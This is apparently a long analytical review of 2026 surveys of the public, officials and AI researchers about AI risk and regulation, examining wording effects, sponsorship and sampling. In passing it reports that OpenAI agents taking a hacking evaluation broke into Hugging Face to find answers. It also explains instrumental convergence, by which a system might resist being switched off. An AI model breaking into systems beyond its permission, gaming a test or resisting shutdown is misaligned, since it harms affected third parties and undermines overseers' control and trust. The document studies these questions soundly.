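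People evidently react more strongly to data centres near them than to AI in general. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The same 1,241 people answered both times, so a change of sample can't explain the rise. However, people can oppose a local data centre without having any view about whether AI systems are safe.

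### How the question changes the answer

An agree/disagree question presents one side of an argument and asks people whether they accept it. Agreeing is polite and easy. The statement also gives respondents a reason to agree, while they have to think of reasons to disagree themselves. Survey researchers call the resulting bias toward agreeing acquiescence, and it should be strongest among people with no settled opinion. Suppose that 70 people in 100 want a rule, 15 oppose it and 15 have never thought about it. If 12 of those last 15 agree with the statement, the poll will show 82% agreement.

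The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the format of a question may affect the answers. The institute, a US think tank that campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its best-known result is that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This was one of three agree/disagree statements, with which between 82% and 86% agreed. Support ran from 59% to 71% when the institute asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal, and from 62% to 78% when it asked them to choose between two approaches to federal oversight.

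The proposals differed, so the format can't take all the blame. An off switch may simply be more popular than a review process, particularly when the question doesn't mention how it would work or what it would cost. But the institute also asked about halting more advanced AI in three ways:

| What voters had to decide | Share favouring a halt |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
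| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Some of the drop after the first row reflects a real difference in policy, since "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's". The drop from 63% to 21% can only come from the alternative that respondents were offered. Most voters seem to want something done and to accept a milder option if there is one. A campaigner for a pause can therefore quote 82% and a company that opposes one can quote 21%, although both figures come from the same respondents over the same two days.

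Leaving out "not sure" has a similar effect. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported making AI companies disclose safety test results and 11% opposed it. Many of the same respondents expressed uncertainty on questions that allowed it. When asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a safety dispute, 35% were not sure. When asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

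### Who pays for the poll

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the topics, the wording and the headline figure. The AI Policy Institute publishes its full wording, and most of its policy questions present each option with the strongest objection to it, but the figure it promotes most prominently comes from a question that didn't. An earlier poll by the institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* cited this result to urge politicians to be more cautious. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which runs the regulation campaign described earlier, found that nearly three quarters of adults favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development.

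Industry surveys can also omit answers that respondents might want to give. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 58% of respondents across the countries covered prioritized "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and 41% prioritized "protecting industries through regulation". Someone who wanted regulation to protect children or prevent cyberattacks had no obvious answer.

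The best check on a sponsored poll is to compare it with polls from organisations that don't campaign on AI. Annenberg found that 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Along with the AP-NORC and Pew results on pace, this suggests that campaign groups are right about the direction of opinion, but that their exact percentages are less reliable. But Verasight, which sponsored its own poll, found 89% support for disclosure, so question format can produce a very high number even when no campaign group is involved.

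In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording and got similar results. That is some reassurance about the online panels the institute recruits from, but it doesn't test whether the wording skewed the answers. Polls also differ on age, and the difference is unexplained. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, rising to 73% of those 65 and over. Pew found the reverse, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm society, against 37% of those over 50. Annenberg and Eom and colleagues also found young adults more negative. The institute polled likely voters and asked about excitement as well as concern, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a campaign deciding which age group to address would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these polls it used.

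### Wanting a rule without knowing much about AI

People can strongly support regulating a technology they know little about, just as airline passengers can want jet engines inspected without knowing how they work. They only need to doubt that the manufacturer will take enough care by itself, and many Americans have that doubt about AI. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, which means many people want AI regulated by a government they don't expect to do it well.

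People can also support AI safety measures without making them a priority, because endorsing a safety test in a survey doesn't require giving anything up. A voter might sincerely want AI systems to have an off switch and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

Such high support gives legislators less guidance than it appears to. Near-unanimous approval of "independent review" does not establish which systems to review or what should count as failing, and most supporters would probably say they didn't know. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, reports similar evidence from Europe. Interest in AI and active searching for information were associated with awareness of EU regulation but did not translate directly into support for legal rules. Support depended more on whether people thought existing efforts went far enough.

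### Are better-informed people more worried?

Whether informed people worry less about AI depends on how being informed is measured. Worry about AI's risks to society hardly varies with education. Eom and colleagues found that 48.3% of people with a high school education or less chose one of the top two levels of risk, as did 48.1% of those with a four-year degree. Graduates were more likely to expect large benefits (27.8% against 20.8%). *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found a similar pattern for AI literacy. People with higher literacy rated automated medical decision systems as somewhat more helpful and fairer, but literacy had no significant relation to how risky people thought the systems were.

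Use of AI makes a bigger difference. These are Annenberg's figures for June and July 2026, where heavy users are people who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month:

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive impact | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Not sure about the impact | 15% | 7% | 5% |
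| Expect harm to privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic overall, but they are just as worried about privacy and most still want more regulation, so their lower pessimism doesn't mean they have adopted the industry's point of view. Heavy use is not evidence of expertise either, given how poorly regular users did on the question about how chatbots work.

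Some research does link knowledge to lower perceived risk. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. Calling this an underestimate assumes that the correct level of risk is known, and for many AI risks it isn't. Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In figures reproduced by Stanford HAI, 73% of experts and 23% of the public are hopeful about how AI will affect people's jobs. But experts have chosen to make a living from AI, so their optimism may not come from knowing more about it.

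People who know more about AI tend to see more benefit in it than people who know less, and mostly see about as much risk. This doesn't show what would happen if the less informed learned more. Dislike of AI may lead people to avoid it and so learn less about it. A third factor, such as a person's job, may also influence both knowledge and attitude. A well-paid analyst whose job AI has made easier has good reasons to use it often and to think well of it. Giving the same tools to a truck driver who expects to lose work to them might not have the same effect.

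Changes over time also cast doubt on the simple reading of the table, that using AI makes people less worried. The share of US adults using chatbots rose from about 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views of AI worsened as use grew. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults, who use it more than older adults do. News about jobs and data centres may have outweighed any calming effect of familiarity, or there may be no such effect.

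Using AI also differs from taking a course about its failures. People who start using a chatbot mostly learn that it is useful, and may go months without noticing a mistake. A course would show them the mistakes in the first hour, so it could easily have the opposite effect on their worries.

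## Surveys of policymakers and business leaders

Officials are harder to survey than the public because there are few of them and they have little time. Researchers have still surveyed US national security staff, US local officials and British members of Parliament about AI. Their answers are relevant to the argument that informed officials write better rules. For that argument to hold, officials must understand AI's risks as well as worry about them.

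### Who answered the national security survey

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, meaning people who work on national security, whether or not they build or use AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked them more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

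The respondents were senior and included former under secretaries and retired generals. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing a survey that took 30 to 50 minutes.

In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. National security staff who never think about AI had little chance of being invited. The researchers call the sample a cross-section of the national security establishment, but acknowledge that it probably contains too many people who see AI as an important issue. The results therefore represent AI specialists in national security better than the Pentagon as a whole.

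Many of the results come from only part of the sample:

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Main sample | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | Main sample | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
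| Is that risk above the level society should accept? | The 56 who gave a definite answer on both | 45% above, 16% in the same range, 39% below |
| Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its scope in cyberspace? | 42, mostly cybersecurity experts | 28% somewhat confident, none highly confident |
| Is it a good idea to integrate AI into nuclear command systems? | 42, mostly defence and weapons experts | 50% concerned, 21% positive |
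| Does AI raise the risk of biological weapons development? | 25, mostly weapons experts | 33% said it already does, 37% said it will within two to three years |

### Losing control, and how much risk is too much

When respondents ranked the threats from AI, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. The typical respondent still estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within a decade.

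That is hard to reconcile with the answers about catastrophe. Most respondents gave a catastrophe on the scale described in the table less than a 10% chance, and a majority put human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who answered 33% for loss of control and 5% for catastrophe must believe that roughly 85% or more of losses of control would not kill 10 million people by 2050, since 0.05 ÷ 0.33 is about 0.15.

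This could be a considered view, because people might hand more and more decisions to machines without anybody dying. But respondents may also have meant different things by loss of human control, from an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment for a weekend to a system that nobody can ever switch off. The answers vary so widely that the median is a poor guide to the likelihood of either event.

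The survey also closed just before reports of real incidents made its subject much less hypothetical. On 21 July, six days after the last responses, OpenAI published an account of a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and broke into the platform to look for some of the answers. By 6 August, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the magazine WIRED had reported further incidents. IST's researchers suggest using the survey as a baseline. Asking the same people the same questions again could show how far the incidents changed officials' minds without any campaign or briefing.

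The result IST publicised most comes from the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they consider acceptable. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. They make up about 34 of the 111 respondents, although the report's foreword describes them as a majority of respondents. About a quarter of those asked said they were too uncertain to set an acceptable level.

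The count of 34 respondents "at or above" their limit may be too high, because respondents chose ranges. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% could choose the same range on both questions and be counted as "at or above" the limit despite being below it. Only the 45%, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was too high. On a separate question about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The group is cautious, but most of its members do not appear to think the country is running an intolerable risk.

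### Nuclear and biological weapons

Among respondents, 96% agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications. These rules are easy to support because US policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions.

The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions had more specific worries. Asked for their top three risks, 62% named wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI, and 62% named automation bias under time pressure. In their written answers, they feared an accidental war more than a deliberate strike. A military officer faces the same problem as the benefits clerk, but with far higher stakes. If a usually reliable system gives a false missile warning, the officer may have only minutes to check it, and some respondents doubted that any reliable check would be possible in that time.

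On biological weapons, the 33% and 37% in the table represent about eight and nine people. The figures have also been misreported. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk and that 33% expected it to within two to three years. These add up to 103% because the 70% is the total for "already" and "soon" together. Mauro (2026) reproduced the remark uncorrected in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, in IST's newsletter.

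Hopkins also found more agreement about the danger among survey respondents than among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. Some respondents shared those people's doubts, arguing that designing a pathogen is easier than growing, storing and spreading it. Security specialists might worry more because they know more about attackers or less about laboratories, but the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

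The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, contains two more errors of this kind. It says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. If every respondent had given the event a one-in-three chance, the median would be the same, but none would have expected it to happen. The press release also says that 93% of the cybersecurity group favoured mandatory regulations, but 93% favoured some kind of standard and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. A legislator's aide is more likely to read the press release than the report, which is almost 90 pages long, so these errors could misinform officials.

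### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares survey responses from 524 officials in spring 2022 with responses from 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, on 30 November 2022. The paper's authors knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' views, a survey of 690 local officials by Horowitz and Khan about the adoption of technologies such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

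The officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, but their expectations about AI's impacts and their support for specific policies did not change significantly.

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly more than sampling error. But the surveys could easily have missed a real shift of four or five points in support for a particular policy. They therefore show only that support for each specific policy changed much less than general support for regulation did.

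The two rounds used separate samples, so differences in who answered might explain some of the rise, but the samples would have had to differ greatly to explain all of it. For example, if 80% of Democratic officials and 40% of Republican ones supported regulation in both years, the Democratic share of the sample would have had to rise from 40% to 85% for total support to go from 56% to 74% without anybody changing their mind.

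Because the surveys used separate samples, they also cannot show how individual officials' views changed. The same net change would result if 18 in every 100 officials came to support regulation and none turned against it, or if 30 came to support it and 12 turned against it. The surveys also had no comparison group, so they cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

If ChatGPT was responsible, its release acted as a huge, unplanned awareness campaign. It made local officials more supportive of regulation in general, without a comparable change in what they expected AI to do or which rules they wanted. That might satisfy a campaigner who needs votes for a bill, but it is weaker support for the argument that awareness leads to better rules, because writing a good rule depends on knowing which harm it should prevent. The evidence is also dated, since the officials of 2023 had seen chatbots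 but not AI agents that hack other companies.

### British members of Parliament

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted in June 2023, found that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The technology news site Verdict reported from the same research that 69% of MPs lacked confidence in regulators, and that fewer than one in ten thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. Appraise is an advocacy group for AI policy and professionals, so a finding that Parliament lacks expertise serves its interests.

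The 23% is low compared with the 45% of American adults who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI. The MPs' figure is probably lower because their question was more specific, not because they know less.

In another YouGov survey for Appraise, 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums, according to the Scottish technology site DIGIT. The survey covered just over 100 of the 650 MPs, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. MPs' comfort with AI evidently depends on how it is used, so a single figure for their "trust in AI" wouldn't mean much.

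The July 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons, so the 2023 percentages do not describe its current members. García Martínez's later briefings suggest that the new MPs were not much better informed when they arrived.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Business leaders can act on a risk without waiting for a law, so a survey can in principle compare what they fear with what they do. Many surveys of executives come from companies with something to sell. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite one from February 2026 by Darktrace, which sells AI-based cybersecurity. Of more than 1,500 security leaders, 96% agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The same survey described attackers using AI to overwhelm security teams. Both findings are plausible, but they also support Darktrace's case for its products. They don't show whether any respondents had changed how their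 own companies use AI.

An executive can sincerely recognise a risk and still do nothing about it. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient bad advice, most of the harm falls on the patient, but the hospital would have to pay for all of the testing needed to check the chatbot properly. A cautious company may also lose business to a careless one. To detect this inaction, a survey would have to follow each question about concern with one about what the company has done, such as how much it spent on testing last year or whether it had ever cancelled an AI project because it was unsafe.

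The heads of the leading AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale, and say so publicly. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on companies and government to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

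Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. In it, he asks Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside the laboratories. Laboratories would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

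These leaders are asking for laws that would restrain their own companies, while those companies keep building more capable models. Doing both is consistent if pausing makes the world safer only when every leading laboratory does it, and a laboratory that pauses alone just falls behind. Amodei makes this argument in his September essay, saying that regulation would cover companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily.

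### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, rejects that account. After the September essay, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to. He added that both already have a commercial reason to be careful, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

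The strength of this reply depends on how far behind the competition is. Two leaders who both wait 90 days will still be ahead if their nearest rival needs six months to catch up, but not if it needs six weeks, and that rival may be less careful. Amodei's conduct gives Sacks some support. According to VandeHei and Allen, the November essay disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to. The delay is also better evidence of sincerity than either essay, because the company gave something up.

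Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by keeping competitors out. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a start-up can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $20 million.

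The American Conservative adds that the rules could handicap the open-source models that compete with Anthropic's. It also objects that METR, one of the evaluators that would inspect laboratories, has ties to Anthropic's leadership through funding and family.

The argument about fixed costs is economically sound, but it applies much more to some designs of the law than to others. Amodei's earlier proposal covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would exempt the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection about evaluators is easier to answer, since Congress could have a public agency choose and pay them.

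The dispute often focuses on whether Amodei means what he says. Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025, charging Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark with a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking, which seems right. But their sincerity doesn't answer the charge, because people's motives for proposing a rule don't determine whether it enriches their company or prevents a disaster. Legislators would do better to ask what the rule covers, who pays for it and which harm it stops.

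Congress had passed no law in response to the warnings when VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December, eleven weeks after the first essay. That is a short time for a legislature, and it included an election. But the warnings were also poorly received. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Critics of the deficit model would have predicted this, since officials in Washington had heard the information from some of the best-informed people in the world and many did not trust the source.

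### Opinion and understanding

MPs said how well they felt they understood AI, and the national security respondents reported which AI concepts they were familiar with. None of the results above comes from a test of officials' knowledge, so these self-ratings have the same weakness as those in polls of the public.

One question in the national security survey accidentally tested respondents' understanding. It asked for the dates by which advanced AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The dates should get later as the chance rises, but two respondents gave them in reverse and another 17 in an order that made no sense. Some respondents evidently struggled with the format, which is a reason for caution about other answers that depend on probabilities, but the errors don't show that they misunderstood AI.

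Although 87% of respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from public data, only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. IST sees this as another sign of poor understanding, which seems unfair to the respondents. They could choose only three threats, and someone who chose biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks may still have understood the danger of inference well.

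Respondents were much more critical of their colleagues. In written answers, they complained about senior officials without technical expertise and a government that relies on AI companies to tell it what AI can do. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Asked what would help or hinder the armed forces in adopting AI, they mentioned workforce skills most often. Their specialism in AI may incline them to say that others should know more about it, but they also see what happens when officials can't distinguish marketing claims from test results.

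The survey's median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in every field by 2032. Such dates are close to professional forecasters' predictions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take this as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in capability. But the groups may instead have been reading the same company announcements. If officials learn about AI mainly from the companies that build it, their agreement with Amodei's or Altman's warnings adds little independent evidence that those warnings are true.

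A better test would give officials a draft rule and a realistic case and ask what would happen. For example, if a bill required a company's board to approve each new model, an official who understands the problem should notice that the board may have strong commercial reasons to say yes. One of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed would probably have missed this.

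## Surveys of AI researchers and engineers

The argument for training engineers assumes that they lack some safety knowledge, but PauseAI doubts that this is true at the leading laboratories. Surveys can measure how well researchers know the safety literature and whether those who know it better are more worried. So far, these surveys have mostly reached people in universities and few of the engineers who work on the most capable systems.

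### Who knows the terms

The most direct evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

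Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Six of the terms show the pattern:

| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
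| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on each other | 41% |

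Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments about losing control of AI. Systems built to cut a factory's energy bill and to win at chess have unrelated goals, but each will do better at its task if nobody switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper shows that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Roughly another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term but didn't know what it meant. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so the abstract understates researchers' familiarity with the concept.

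The two machine-learning terms at the bottom of the table are a reason for caution about what the survey measured, because experts can evidently use an idea without knowing its name. Training a model on data usually involves some form of empirical risk minimisation, yet 43% of these experts barely knew the phrase. The same may apply to instrumental convergence, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term well.

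Concern was fairly broad despite the unfamiliarity with the vocabulary. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want the people working on the technology to be concerned about it.

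Field reports results separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers, but the last two groups are very small. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, and every average for industry staff is a whole number of fourteenths, so the results almost certainly come from seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff. The percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 respondents, not 111. On a five-point scale, industry staff were slightly less inclined than safety researchers to say that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.14). The two averages would have been equal if one safety researcher had answered two points lower.

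### One worry, a probability or a principle

A much larger survey seems to suggest the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the written replies into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of replies fell under existential risk, the category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) were all more common.

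To see how this fits with Field's 77%, suppose a researcher is certain that AI will fill elections with false information and believes it has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the same median estimate for extinction in a survey of 2,778 researchers. This researcher may well write "misinformation" when asked for one worry, but will probably also agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A journalist could use these answers to report either that researchers dismiss extinction or that they fear it.

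| What researchers had to answer | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the one thing that most worries you | O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Give the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Say how much society should prioritise AI safety research | Grace and colleagues | 70% said more than now |
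| Agree or disagree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field | 77% agreed |

An open question doesn't suggest an answer, so nobody in the 2024 survey could name extinction just because the questionnaire had mentioned it. But a concern that comes a close second counts no more than one the respondent has never had. A probability question measures how likely respondents think an outcome is, not how much they care about it, and it requires a number from people who may never have had one in mind. Agreeing with a principle is easier than answering either kind of question, and people's tendency to agree with statements they are shown may inflate the total, as in polls of the public.

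The 3.4% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Because one reply could receive up to three codes, the four categories together cover at most 10.4% of replies. The coders might also have put a fear of engineered pandemics under malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to a focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most, but not that they think the risk is negligible, because the question wasn't about how large they think that risk is.

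### Researchers compared with the public

The same survey compared researchers with the British public, using two earlier polls from 2023. Researchers were far more positive about AI. 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and fewer than 1% thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36%. But when they picked possible harms from a list, the top three for both groups were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public polls had no equivalent of the "one thing" question, so the comparison can't show whether researchers are less worried about extinction than other people.

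O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This fits the pattern among better-informed members of the public.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found less caution among researchers on the narrower question of AI that might have experiences of its own. In that survey, 68% of researchers agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, compared with 85% of the public, and about a fifth of researchers disagreed. These answers concern an unusual kind of AI, so they are a poor guide to views about safeguards in general.

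### Earlier surveys and their successors

AI researchers have supported more safety research for at least several years. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from two top conferences in autumn 2019. Of those who answered the question, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of that rise may come from a change in the definition of safety, since the 2016 version mentioned long-term existential risks and the 2019 version described making systems robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions. By 2023 the share was 70% under a definition close to that of 2016, which is better evidence that opinion changed.

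After reading the 2019 definition, only 3% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues said they were not familiar with AI safety at all. But someone who has made an image classifier more robust could truthfully claim familiarity without ever having encountered the term "instrumental convergence".

AI Impacts, the Californian research group behind the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, is best known for its figures on extinction, but these are inconsistent. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different random group gave a median of 10% to the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. The timing forecasts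 had a similar problem. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, even though an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, tells critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Grace adds that 15% of those invited took part, compared with 4% in O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, but that figure matches the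 number who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

Grace argues persuasively that worried researchers did not inflate the median, but her argument does less to support the 5% figure itself. The median stays at 5% among respondents who have hardly thought about the subject, which may reflect a real shared suspicion or may be what people write to mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

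Newer surveys differ from earlier ones mainly in whom they ask. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the *FAQ* in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, only nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Because 99% of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, the survey provides little evidence of what ordinary engineers know.

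### The letter from inside the companies

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of those companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models. The number passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

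The letter is good evidence that some of the people who build AI, including some of the most senior, are concerned about losing control of it. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter can't show how common the concern is, because employees chose whether to sign and the list contains no information about those who saw the letter and ignored it. The list is also heavily weighted towards Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the first day's list, gives 533 signatories from Anthropic (47% of the names), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many of the job titles mention safety or alignment, while others belong to recruiters and sales staff.

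Signing also didn't commit anyone to much. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now. The signatories also disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, so their employees were hardly defying management. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, and some of them may have expected trouble at work.

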